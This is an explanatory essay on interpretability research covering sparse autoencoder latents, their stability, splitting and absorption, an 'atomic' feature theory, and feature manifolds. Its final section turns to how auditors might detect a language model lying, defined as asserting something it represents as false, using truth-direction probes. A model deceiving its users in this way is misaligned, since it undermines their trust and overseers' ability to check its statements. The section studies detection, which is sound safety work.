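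Meta-SAEs are a bigger problem for them, because the results suggest that larger dictionaries also fill up with latents that aren't basic. A meta-SAE is an SAE trained on the directions of another SAE instead of on activations. Leask and colleagues trained one with 2,304 entries on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 SAE, and it rebuilt each direction from about four entries on average. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, electricity, German things and words starting with a capital E. The researchers then gave a language model descriptions of a latent's entries and asked it to pick out that latent from five options. It chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The entries also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar size, so the larger SAE seems to have combined attributes that a smaller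 one keeps apart. Training for sparsity favours such combinations, as in the earlier example of coloured shapes.

However, the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. The rest may be noise, or it may include something specific to Einstein, since "famous German scientist" also fits Max Planck and the network can presumably tell the two apart. If it does include something specific to Einstein, the latent mixes several general features with a specific one that could still be basic.

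### The same data, different latents

Paulo and Belrose tested whether SAEs trained on the same data learn the same latents. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. An algorithm then paired the latents to maximize their average similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent were shared, and only 30 per cent for SAEs with 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama 3 8B. The share of latents without a counterpart fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

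Some of these orphans, as Paulo and Belrose call them, are easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in the other SAE fired on fragments of words, and the two had a cosine similarity of 0.10. Overlap rose with longer training, fell with larger dictionaries, and was higher for SAEs trained with a penalty on total activation strength than for TopK designs. Earlier studies that used such a penalty on GPT-2, with smaller dictionaries, had found more than 90 per cent overlap.

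Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated the probability that a latent similar to each one would appear in another run. The average was about 0.75, but few latents were near it. Most reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none.

This looks like two classes, but applying a cut-off at 0.7 to a continuum could produce the same pattern. If the latents' typical best cosines were spread evenly from 0.4 to 1, and each varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03, about 84 per cent of latents would pass the cut-off in either more than 95 per cent of runs or fewer than 5 per cent. Paulo and Belrose's data are better evidence for two classes, because the cosines have two peaks even without a cut-off.

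Whether or not there is a real gap, "stable" is a projectible label. Stable latents fire more than twice as often as unstable ones on average. Their descriptions mention phrases in 32 per cent of cases, against 4 per cent for unstable latents, which more often respond to substrings, capitals or punctuation. GPT-5 identified a latent's group from its description alone with 88 per cent accuracy. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched latents off, losing stable ones did much more harm to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions, even though they switched off four times as many unstable latents because those fire less often.

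As a group, unstable latents span much the same region of activation space in every run, so they are not just noise. Suppose, as an invented example, that one SAE has three latents along the three axes of a space, and another has latents along (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3, which are also perpendicular and of length one. Both sets span the same space, but the highest cosine between a direction in one and a direction in the other is 0.67, so by the usual standard the two SAEs have no latents in common. If nothing in the network singles out either set, the region is real but there is no correct list of directions within it.

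### Splitting and absorption

As a dictionary grows, one broad latent often gives way to several narrow ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. In an early case, a latent for base64 (a way of encoding data as text) split into three, for letters, digits and encoded text. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give a more detailed example in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They ran 200,000 common English words, one at a time, through an embedding model, which turns a whole text into a single vector. For each latent, the table shows the percentage of words with a given beginning on which it fired.

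| Dictionary size | Latent for | ab- | ah- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | a- | 96 | 100 | 88 | 99 |
| 2,048 | a- | 24 | 100 | 34 | 39 |
| 2,048 | ab- | 87 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,048 | ap- | 0 | 0 | 89 | 0 |
| 2,048 | as- | 0 | 3 | 0 | 78 |
| 131,072 | a- | 95 | 100 | 93 | 98 |

In a sparse autoencoder with 512 latents, one latent detects words beginning with "a". With 2,048 latents, the best candidate for a general "a" latent misses most words in three of the four groups, and narrower latents detect them instead. With 131,072 latents, a general latent appears again.

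In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) say that splitting need not be a problem, because the narrow latents are easy to identify and can be used together. They worry more about absorption, where a latent keeps its general meaning but acquires odd exceptions. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, they found a latent that fires on most words starting with S but not on "short", and another that fires on "short" instead. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction a probe finds for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction.

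Switching off the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's preference for S when naming the word's first letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the part of the latent along the probe's direction, switching it off had no significant effect. The model therefore did represent "short" as starting with S, but the SAE had stored this information in the latent for the word.

The training objective rewards absorption whenever one feature implies another. As with the coloured shapes, representing "short" with one latent for the word and another for "starts with S" takes a total strength of 2. A single latent along the sum of the two directions takes only 1.41, and the "starts with S" latent can stay inactive. Chanin and colleagues created artificial data in which one feature was present in 25 per cent of inputs and another in 5 per cent, always together with the first. Absorption lowers the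 average total strength needed for this pair from 0.30 to 0.27, and the SAE they trained absorbed the general feature. When the features occurred independently, it recovered all of them.

They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, hundreds in all, and wider and sparser SAEs had more of it. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for SAEs, gives the example of a latent that fires on 95 per cent of words starting with S and misses an arbitrary 5 per cent. A category defined by such a latent would have exceptions that match nothing in English spelling or in what the network has learned about it.

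### The atomic theory

Peng and colleagues argue that a network can have one basic list of features even though SAEs behave in all these ways. They start from a postulate. For every text *x*, the network's vector is

*f*(*x*) = *z*₁(*x*)*a*₁ + *z*₂(*x*)*a*₂ + … + *z*_M(*x*)*a*_M.

The *a*'s are fixed directions, which they call atoms. The *z*'s are strengths that are never negative, and at most *K* of them are above zero for any text. The atoms must also be distinguishable. If *v* is any list of coefficients with at most 2*K* non-zero entries, and *Av* is the sum of the atoms weighted by *v*, then

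‖*Av*‖ ≥ γ‖*v*‖ for some fixed γ above zero.

This means no two combinations of *K* atoms give the same vector, so the strengths can in principle be recovered from the vector alone.

Their uniqueness theorem adds a condition called richness. For every choice of *K* atoms, there must be texts that activate exactly those atoms, with strengths that vary so freely that no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces contains them all. Now take any rival dictionary that reproduces every vector exactly and whose directions are distinguishable in the same sense. It must be identical to the atomic one, apart from the order of its entries, if it satisfies any of the following:

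- it has the same number of directions and the same maximum number active at once;
- its maximum number active is lower;
- it has fewer directions, and its maximum number active is below 2*K*.

So a rival that saves even one direction must sometimes use at least twice as many at once. Peng and colleagues compare this to inventing vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might coin the word "sidewalktree", but would then need a clumsy phrase for a tree on its own.

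The proof is easiest to follow when the two dictionaries have the same size and the same *K*. Texts that use a given set of *K* atoms spread through a *K*-dimensional subspace. The rival dictionary has only finitely many sets of *K* directions, and finitely many smaller subspaces can't cover a larger one, so a single set of rival directions must span that same subspace. If two sets of atoms have just one atom in common, their subspaces meet only along that atom's line. The corresponding rival subspaces must meet along the line of one rival direction, so the atom and the rival direction are the same.

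Lack of richness also explains why two lists worked equally well for the coloured shapes. Every picture had exactly one colour and one shape at equal strength, so none was faintly red but strongly round. If the strengths had varied independently, a single latent for red-and-round could not have reproduced them. Whether a list is unique therefore depends on the range of inputs as well as on the network.

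Real SAEs are probably much smaller than the full list of atoms, and they never reconstruct vectors perfectly. Peng and colleagues deal with this in a second theorem, the recovery principle. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of texts in which atom *i* is active, and let *T*(*m*) be the sum of these shares for all atoms beyond the *m* most common. A dictionary of size *m* recovers atom *i* if

*p*ᵢ ≥ *C* × *T*(*m*),

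where *C* is a constant. This assumes that training used the right *K* and came close to the lowest possible error. A small dictionary should thus contain the most common atoms instead of coarse mixtures of everything, and a larger one should keep them and add rarer ones. A third theorem covers hierarchies, in which a "child" such as "ab-" is never active without its "parent" "a-". The theory makes three predictions:

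- Many latents in a small SAE should have matches in every larger one.
- SAEs trained on different texts should share the latents that are common in both.
- Large enough SAEs should contain parents as well as children, so parents that disappear through splitting should return.

Peng and colleagues tested these on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, using about 90 million vectors from each and SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73 per cent of the directions for Gemini and 69 per cent for Nemotron had a match in all five larger SAEs. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions, whereas principal components from the same collections shared at most 15 per cent and usually almost none. For hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species, the best single latents were on average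 most accurate at the two largest SAE sizes. The latent for "a-" is one of the parent latents that disappear and then reappear.

### Testing the argument

A computer proof checker has verified the theorems, but whether their assumptions fit real networks remains open. The richness assumption strictly fails for any finite set of texts, because the strengths for each text lie on a single line through the origin, so a finite number of lines contains them all. Assuming richness may still be a harmless idealisation. The assumption that every combination of *K* atoms occurs is harder to accept. With 100,000 atoms and *K* = 64, there are about 10²³¹ combinations, most of which probably correspond to nothing anyone could write.

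Hierarchies violate richness outright, because a child never appears alone. Peng and colleagues accept that the directions are then no longer unique. If *p* is the parent's direction and *c* the child's, then for any number λ

*z*ₚ*p* + *z*꜀*c* = (*z*ₚ + λ*z*꜀)*p* + *z*꜀(*c* − λ*p*).

When λ is at or above zero, both sides are legitimate descriptions with the same number of active latents. Only the pattern of when each latent is active stays the same between them. Because many concepts belong to hierarchies, this significantly weakens the claim that a network has one determinate list of directions.

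The same equation shows where the theory conflicts with the work on absorption. Setting λ to −1 gives absorption, in which the child's latent points along *c* + *p* and the parent's strength becomes *z*ₚ − *z*꜀. In Chanin and colleagues' artificial data, both strengths are always 1, so the parent's latent is inactive whenever the child is present. Peng and colleagues assume that a child can be stronger than its parent, which would sometimes make the difference negative. Full absorption is then impossible, because an SAE cannot express a negative strength. Chanin and colleagues did find absorption in real language models, and concluded that changing the size or sparsity of an SAE would not fix it. But the Gemma SAEs they tested for absorption had at most about 65,000 latents, so they could have missed a recovery at larger sizes.

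The return of lost parents is also weaker evidence than it seems. Peng and colleagues let their SAEs use more latents per text as the dictionaries grew, from 32 at the smaller sizes to 128 at the two largest. When they let the smaller SAEs use 128 too, the dip disappeared. They infer that splitting comes mostly from allowing too few active latents, which agrees with the finding that sparser SAEs absorb more. If so, the parent returns because more latents can be active, not because the dictionary is larger. The recovery principle also assumes that the researcher has set *K* exactly right. Simulations suggest some leeway, but nobody knows the true *K* of a real network.

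The recovery principle also guarantees much less than the experiments found. If the share of texts containing an atom falls with the square of its rank, the guaranteed number of recovered atoms grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size. Quadrupling the dictionary would only double that number, so the guaranteed fraction would shrink as the dictionary grew. The 70 per cent result is encouraging, but the theory did not predict it. Nearly 30 per cent of the latents had no match in at least one larger SAE, and between 41 and 74 per cent had none across collections of text. The standard for a match is also fairly loose, since two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart. Two directions would almost never be that close by chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but they can still differ in meaning.

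Principal components are an easy baseline to beat because they must be orthogonal, and components with nearly equal variance can rotate from one sample to the next. SAEs trained on a network with random weights would be a more demanding control, since Heap and colleagues found that these SAEs also produce latents with good descriptions.

Embedding models are also a special case, because they produce one vector per text for search and comparison. Most SAE research studies layers inside text-generating models, where later layers still have to compute with each vector. Peng and colleagues name such layers as the natural next test. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that it is poorly understood whether SAEs learn dictionaries that meet the conditions for uniqueness, and suggests that their simple encoders may be unable to find the sparse solutions that the theory describes.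 The best dictionary for a dataset also has structure even if the data don't come from sparse features, a case that *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) analyses, so recurring latents don't prove that the model's representations are built from atoms.

In their work on meta-SAEs, Leask and colleagues describe the latents of a large SAE as compounds of those in a small one. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, write the "ab-" direction in the 2,048-latent SAE as 0.85 times the "ab-" direction in the largest SAE plus 0.36 times its "a-" direction, and call such a mixture a molecule. Either set of latents can be used to describe the other, so calling one of them atomic requires a further reason. Peng and colleagues offer a reason to favor the larger SAE. Latents for different word beginnings had a median cosine of 0.144 in the SAE with 32,768 latents and 0.008 in the one with 131,072,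 as one would expect if the larger SAE has separated out the component they share.

The theory is most persuasive when it explains why results about stability seem to conflict. If the common atoms are settled and the rare ones are not, SAEs should have both stable and unstable latents, and the stable ones should fire more often, as Gerasimov and colleagues found. The share of matching latents can also fall as SAEs get larger, even while the number of matches grows. In Paulo and Belrose's data, 42 per cent of 32,768 latents matched, or about 13,800, compared with 30 per cent of 131,000, or about 39,000, although these figures come from different networks. Their observation that some orphans fired more often than latents shared by all nine SAEs fits the theory less well.

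### Other models and human concepts

If atoms reflect the structure of what networks describe, separately trained networks should share some of them. Peng and colleagues compared the activity of latents in their two largest SAEs, one for each embedding model, on the same texts. About 11,000 pairs, or 8 per cent of each dictionary, had a correlation of at least 0.7, and 27,000 had one of at least 0.5. The shared latents included ones for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and species of milkvetch. Peng and colleagues suggest that any efficient system of description tends towards the same concepts, and point out that nearly all human languages have words for "river" and "knee". A simpler explanation is that both models learned from similar human writing, which already divides the world in this way.

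Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, propose two standards for a basic unit. Fidelity is the share of variance in the activations that the units reconstruct. Stability measures whether they remain distinguishable when several are active at once. If at most *K* units are active and μ is the highest similarity between any two of them, combinations are certain to be distinguishable when

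μ < 1/(2*K* − 1).

With ten active units, the similarity between any two units must stay below 1/19, or about 0.05. A single pair of near-duplicates would make a whole dictionary fail, so the stability score is the highest quantile of similarity and sparsity at which the condition still holds. Neurons have high fidelity but low stability, while publicly available SAEs are more stable but less faithful. Hu and colleagues trained SAEs in which a latent fires only if its input passes a positive or a negative threshold. Their stability was above 98 per cent in all eight combinations of model and dataset, and their fidelity ranged from 86 to 97 per cent.

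They also found a correlation of 0.71 between stability and monosemanticity. Each of the 40 data points was an average for one combination of dataset, network and SAE design, so the result shows that designs with more distinguishable latents tend to have more monosemantic ones. It doesn't show that the more distinguishable latents within a single SAE are more monosemantic. Stability in this sense also doesn't mean that a latent will reappear in another run. The two rotated sets of axes in the earlier example are both perfectly distinguishable but share no directions.

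Hu and colleagues then compared their atoms with HowNet, a database in which experts describe concepts using small units of meaning called sememes. For each sememe, they looked for the atom, or combination of atoms from different layers, that best picked out the entities the experts had labelled with it. A single atom was enough for only about 1 per cent of sememes, and most needed more than six. Combinations were bound to do at least as well as single atoms because the search could always add more, but the rarity of good single matches is still informative. One sememe usually corresponds to many atoms, and changing one atom can disturb several concepts at once. So a network could have a determinate list of atoms that includes none of the categories people want to name.

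### The strong feature hypothesis

In 2024, Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, objected to the strong feature hypothesis, which underlies the search for a complete list of features. It holds that a network's whole computation consists of operations on directions, each with a meaning that people can understand. If it were true, a large enough catalogue of features would fully describe the network. Smith saw good evidence for the weaker claim that networks represent some things as directions. Finding many directions with clear meanings supports that claim, but it doesn't show that the whole computation consists of operations on them.

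Smith doubted that the world divides neatly into simple concepts. "Dog" might be one concept or a compound of breeds, and an SAE with enough latents could assign a separate latent to every training example. He compared this to a character in a Jorge Luis Borges story who remembers everything, cannot generalise, and gives each number its own name. A direction can also have a clear function without representing a simple concept. For example, a variable that counts how many times a program has repeated a step corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, so a researcher who looked only at the texts that activate it might never work out its function.

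His deeper objection, which he took from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can know something without representing it anywhere. A chess program may prefer one move to another because of a search through thousands of positions. It stores the preference somewhere, but the reasons for it exist only in the search as a whole. If every piece of knowledge needed an explicit representation, the system would also need a representation of how to use that one, and so on without end. Some of the machinery must therefore do the right thing without an explicit representation telling it how.

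Looking back on the argument, Smith thought he had been too cautious and should have called the strong hypothesis wrong. He thought the regress refuted any version in which every feature has a human meaning. He found it more defensible to claim that directions are a network's main internal format, whatever they mean, but he was still sceptical of that. He thought the field had largely moved away from the strong hypothesis, and that SAEs were still useful as approximations for exploration.

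The regress refutes the idea that a network recognises Arabic just because it has an Arabic feature, since something must still compute and use that feature. The atomic theory could still be true, because it concerns the format of the vectors, even if much of what a network knows lies in its weights. But even a unique and complete list of atoms would not cover everything the network can do.

Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should try several dictionary sizes and use the one that suits their task. Paulo and Belrose similarly regard an SAE's latents as a useful way to divide up activation space, without claiming that they are the features the network truly uses. This is close to Dupré's view that carpenters and botanists can classify cedar differently and both be right. The choice still isn't arbitrary, because some latents recur across runs and dictionary sizes while others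 don't, and a researcher can check which kind she is relying on. For some tasks, it may be best not to use a dictionary at all. When Chanin and colleagues compared ways of detecting a word's first letter, none of the SAEs did as well as an ordinary linear probe.

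## Months, years and positions: features that divide a continuous quantity

A single direction in activation space suits a quantity that runs from less to more, but it works poorly for the months because it puts January and December at opposite ends, although they are neighbours in the calendar. If the months instead sit 30 degrees apart on a circle in some plane of activation space, each is equally far from the next, and adding three months is a quarter turn. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Joshua Engels and colleagues reported that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Researchers call such shapes feature manifolds, which are curved, continuous shapes along which a network represents a graded quantity.

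Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, filled sentences such as "They are … years old" with 99 ages, 150 temperatures, 420 combinations of day and time, and 199 years. They then applied PCA to the activations in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Ages and temperatures formed lines, days formed a circle, and years formed a helix. When they moved an activation in small steps from one temperature to another, the probabilities of words such as "cold", "nice" and "hot" changed smoothly. So the later layers use temperature, and they seem to treat it as continuous.

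### How a sparse dictionary divides a curve

An SAE has to describe such a shape as a sum of straight directions whose strengths are never negative. For a circle of radius one centred on zero, three directions 120 degrees apart are enough, because every point lies between two of them. Larger sets of directions reconstruct the circle equally well with less total strength, a quantity that SAE training often penalises.

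| Latents, evenly spaced | Arc on which each is active | Average total strength |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 240° | 1.65 |
| 6 | 120° | 1.10 |
| 12 | 60° | 1.02 |
| 24 | 30° | 1.01 |

The penalty therefore favours several latents that each cover a short arc and overlap with their neighbours. Bhalla and colleagues call this tiling. The circle has no edges, and the width of each tile depends only on how many latents the SAE assigns to the circle.

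An invented example shows how this affects labels. Suppose a network places years along an arc, three degrees apart, and one latent points at 1995. Its encoder takes the dot product with that direction, subtracts 0.87, and replaces negative results with zero. The latent is then active for every year from 1986 to 2004. The passages that activate it most strongly mention years near the middle of that range, so an automatic labeller might well call it "the 1990s". But its activation is 74 per cent of the maximum for 1990 and 62 per cent for 1989, and it declines smoothly to 16 per cent for 1986, with no sharp change at the start of the decade.

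A larger dictionary might have a narrower latent that points at 1993 and subtracts 0.97. It would be active from 1989 to 1997 and could easily get the same label, but anyone who used it to find texts about the 1990s would miss 1998 and 1999.

In the real SAEs, the latents' activations also rose and fell smoothly along the years, with overlapping ranges. But most SAEs had some latents that tracked the last digit, becoming active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. So decades may not be entirely arbitrary for this network. Llama 3.1's tokenizer splits "1995" into "199" and "5", which makes the decade a separate item in the input. A decade latent could reflect how people write numbers, even if the network represents time itself as continuous.

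### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold:

- **Capture.** A small, fixed group of latents is active along the whole shape, and their strengths vary with position. The group is no larger than the number of dimensions the shape occupies, which is two for a circle.
- **Shattering.** Each latent covers its own region with little overlap, and one takes over from the next along the shape.
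- **Dilution.** Several latents cover each region, and the active group changes gradually along the shape. Many latents are partly redundant, and no small group accounts for the whole.

They first tested SAEs on artificial activations, each the sum of points from four of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. The SAE shattered the shapes when it could use very few latents at once, captured them when it could use somewhat more, and diluted them when it could use more still. The shapes stayed the same, so the differences came entirely from the number of latents the SAE could use.

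For Llama, they trained SAEs of five designs with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and analysed those that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance in the activations. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupied, which is characteristic of dilution. In this regime, the total number of latents is often about ten times the number of dimensions, so a circle, which spans two dimensions, would take up around twenty.

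Patterns of activity can also reveal the regime. Let *s*ᵢ be +1 when latent *i* is active and −1 when it is silent. Bhalla and colleagues fitted the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

P(*s*) ∝ exp(Σ *J*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ + Σ *h*ᵢ*s*ᵢ).

Here *h*ᵢ accounts for how often a latent is active overall, and *J*ᵢⱼ for any remaining tendency of two latents to be active together or to exclude each other. Capture makes the *J* values within a group mostly positive, shattering makes them mostly negative, and dilution gives a mixture. Grouping latents by these values recovered the manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias. It also revealed an unexpected manifold that tracks how imprecise a scientific measurement is. The similarity of the latents' directions did not predict well which ones belonged together, though that comparison used only three latents from each of three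 manifolds.

Different SAEs agreed only weakly on individual directions, but they agreed strongly on the layout of a given manifold. Some of the agreement on layout is guaranteed, because any SAE that reconstructs activations accurately must preserve the distances between them. Still, the agreement suggests that the quantity is the projectible category and that each SAE's tiles are just one way of dividing it. Two SAEs can divide the same curve at different places, which may explain some of the instability that Paulo and Belrose found.

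Tiling also makes it hard to steer with a single latent. If an activation is at January on the circle of months, adding the direction for April at strength 1 moves it to a point between February and March, 41 per cent farther from the centre than the months are. Moving it to April requires removing January as well.

### Rebuilding the curve from separate features

Peng and colleagues, whose atomic theory says that a network has one basic list of features, accept that these shapes exist but argue that such a list can account for them. They gave the Gemini embedding model the 366 dates of a leap year, written as a month and a day, and picked out twelve month-related latents from their largest SAE. PCA on the strengths of these latents produced much the same shape as PCA on the model's full vectors. They got a similar match for 374 colours using eight latents. Their analysis left out the latents'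 directions, so the shapes must come from which latents are active together and how strongly.

A set of month latents can produce a circle only if their strengths are graded. If exactly one latent were active on each date, always at strength 1, any two months would be √2 apart. January would then be no closer to February than to July, and there would be no circle. The circle appears if latents fade in and out, so that late January also activates the February latent a little. On this account, the model has a discrete list of features that can each be active to varying degrees.

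The demonstration isn't evidence for atoms over tiles, because any set of overlapping tiles around a closed loop would also produce a loop, even if the tiles weren't basic units of the network. Peng and colleagues also chose the latents by inspection and kept only fairly bright, saturated colours. Comparing dictionaries of different sizes would be a better test. If the latents are atoms, the common ones should keep the same range as the dictionary grows, whereas tiles should become narrower and more numerous. Temperatures or ages would suit this test better than months, because the calendar already divides the year into twelve named parts.

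The colour latents have some independent support. Peng and colleagues selected them using hex codes, the six-character codes for colours on web pages. The same latents also responded to colours in texts in several languages and in paintings, although the SAE was not trained on the paintings. But Peng and colleagues show only the five strongest texts and images for each latent, so it is unclear how reliably each one responds to its colour. The boundaries between colours could also come from the vocabulary of the training texts.

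### Positions in three-dimensional shapes

*Features Emerge as Discrete States* (Miao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues that a network can itself turn a continuous quantity into separate states. The paper studies Dora-VAE, a network that compresses three-dimensional objects and then rebuilds them. Dora-VAE represents each object with 4,096 vectors, each linked to a point on the object's surface. Miao and colleagues trained an SAE with 512 latents on the vectors of 53,000 objects, allowing an average of eight active latents per vector.

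Most latents were active in a stripe across one axis, and so seemed to indicate that a point was within a certain region. Three smoothly varying features, one for each axis, could in principle have represented the point's position instead. When Miao and colleagues gradually removed a latent, parts of the object faded out in one place and appeared in another without sliding between them. When they replaced one height latent with another, a cobblestone path moved to a new height and kept its form.

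They then removed latents in steps of 5 per cent, in 848,000 separate trials, and measured the error in the rebuilt object. The error usually followed an S-shaped curve, changing little at first, then quickly, then little again. One might expect it to grow steadily if the network used the latent's strength as a smooth scale. The jump in the middle of the curve was sharper for removals that changed the object more.

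The stripes are weak evidence of how the network represents position, because training an SAE that may use only eight latents at a time favors tiling positions even if the network represents them smoothly. Miao and colleagues' own comparisons support this. They trained ten SAEs for each dictionary size and measured how similar the SAEs' directions were after alignment. The average cosine similarity fell from 0.42 with 256 latents to about 0.30 with 512 and 0.21 with 1,024. They suspect this is because there are many ways to tile the same space.

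The S-shaped curves are better evidence, since they come from the network's output and not from the SAE's cut-off, but they aren't conclusive. Dora-VAE's decoder predicts whether each point in space is inside or outside the object. This output is nearly binary, so a smooth change in the vector could still make a surface appear suddenly. Removing one latent also moves the vector in a straight line. If positions lie on a curve, that line soon leaves it, and the output may then come from vectors that no real object would produce.

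Miao and colleagues suggest that training creates the states. Training adjusts a feature's direction in proportion to the feature's strength on the current input, so positions where the feature is strong influence it most, and it might gradually specialise in them. They haven't tested this by following features through training. A more direct test of whether the states exist, which doesn't need a dictionary, would be to move an object a millimetre at a time, encode it at each step, and measure how far the vector moves. Even changes in the vector would indicate a continuous representation, while long pauses and sudden jumps would indicate states.

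### Boundaries that a network learns

People often find it easier to tell two stimuli apart when they lie on opposite sides of a category boundary than when they are equally different but in the same category, an effect psychologists call categorical perception. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2025) explains why a network that learns to classify should develop it too.

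Their measure of sensitivity is Fisher information. Let *x* be a position along a continuum and *f*ᵢ(*x*) the average response of neuron *i*. If all neurons have independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance σ², the network's Fisher information is

*F*(*x*) = Σ *f*ᵢ′(*x*)² / σ².

The Fisher information *F* is large where small changes in *x* change the responses a lot. No unbiased estimate of *x* from the responses can have a standard error below 1/√*F*.

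A second quantity measures how quickly category membership changes. If *P*(*x*) is the probability that an input at *x* belongs to the first of two categories, this quantity is

*C*(*x*) = *P*′(*x*)² / [*P*(*x*)(1 − *P*(*x*))].

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal show that in a wide network with little noise, the noise destroys an amount of information about the category approximately equal to half the average of *C*/*F*. To keep the loss small, the network should be most sensitive where *C* is large. For example, if *P* follows the logistic curve 1/(1 + *e*^(−*kx*)), then *C* equals *k*²*P*(1 − *P*), which is 0.25*k*² at the boundary, where *P* is 0.5, but only about 0.01*k*² where *P* is 0.99. A network whose Fisher information was proportional to *C* would have about 25 times as much at the boundary as where *P* is 0.99.

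They tested this on a network trained to recognise handwritten digits, using 31 images that changed gradually from a 4 into a 9. After training, the network's Fisher information was highest around the boundary between the two digits. In theory, the peak can lie slightly towards the more variable category. A simpler measure, the cosine distance between the network's activations for neighbouring images, gave almost the same curve up to a constant factor.

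The space near the boundary is stretched but not empty. In a similar test with images that changed from a 1 into a 7, many neurons' responses changed smoothly along the whole series, and most steeply in the transition region. If most real images are clearly a 1 or a 7, their activations will form two clusters, but the activation for a deliberately ambiguous image will still fall between them.

Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025), in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, followed the process from layer to layer in small networks. The inputs were two angles, each of which could take any value around a circle. The task divided each circle into two halves and combined the results with a logical rule, such as "and" or "exactly one". To measure stretching, they calculated how far a layer's activation *z* moves when an angle θ changes slightly.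 For a single angle, this is

*g*(θ) = ‖d*z*/dθ‖².

With two angles, *g* becomes a small table that also shows whether changes in the two angles move the activation in similar directions.

After training, the hidden layer stretched the space near the dividing lines of each circle and compressed it elsewhere, which turned each angle into something close to a yes-or-no value. The output layer stretched the space only where the final answer changed. For example, in the "and" task, crossing the dividing line on one circle doesn't change the answer if the other angle is in its "no" half. When Brandon and colleagues compared networks with one and two hidden layers on the "exactly one" task, the two-layer network made the angles discrete in its first layer, while the one-layer network made them discrete and computed the answer at once. So whether a quantity looks discrete can depend on which layer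 a researcher examines.

These boundaries are in the networks themselves and do not depend on an SAE, but they came from the labels used in training. Brandon and colleagues could have divided the circles at any other angle, and the networks would have learned to stretch the space there instead. Such a boundary is conventional, like legal marriage, but it can still support predictions.

The same measurement could show whether a language model has a real boundary between decades. A researcher would take sentences that differ only in the year and measure the cosine distance between the activations for consecutive years. If the model represents years smoothly, the step from 1999 to 2000 should be about as long as the step from 1995 to 1996. A longer step could still come from the change in digits, so she should repeat the test with the Japanese calendar, in which 1999 is Heisei 11 and 2000 is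 Heisei 12. If the step is still unusually long, the model has learned a boundary in time, and at least one edge of a latent labelled "the 1990s" matches that boundary.

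## False statements and lies

An auditor would like to know when a language model says something it represents as false, but "false" could refer to at least three internal properties. The model may represent that a statement is factually false, that it contradicts what the model would otherwise answer, or that it departs from what the user asked for.

Lying involves the second property. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) defines a lie as an assertion the model believes to be false, and the model's belief as whatever it consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie. An honest mistake is therefore false but not a lie. In most collections of test statements the three properties coincide, so a probe trained on one could be detecting any of them.

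### One direction or several

In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that language models represent the truth of simple statements along a direction, and that a probe trained on one topic works on others. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that earlier truth classifiers failed on statements negated with "not". Other groups trained probes on different tasks, got nearly perpendicular directions, and concluded that models represent several notions of truth.

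*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports that in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, a direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and a value near 0 means that the ranking is almost perfectly reversed.

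Lennart Bürger and colleagues had proposed an explanation in 2024, in which truth moves the activation along *g* + *p* in affirmative statements and along *g* − *p* in negated ones. If *p* is longer than *g*, a probe fitted to affirmative statements will rank false negated statements above true ones, although both directions contain *g*. Vicidomini combined the two fitted directions to estimate *g*, and this estimate scored 0.954 on negated statements.

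The size of *p* depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". Between layers 4 and 10, the probes ranked negated sentences almost exactly backwards, but in the middle layers they ranked them correctly. Researchers may therefore disagree about whether truth is one thing partly because they looked at different layers.

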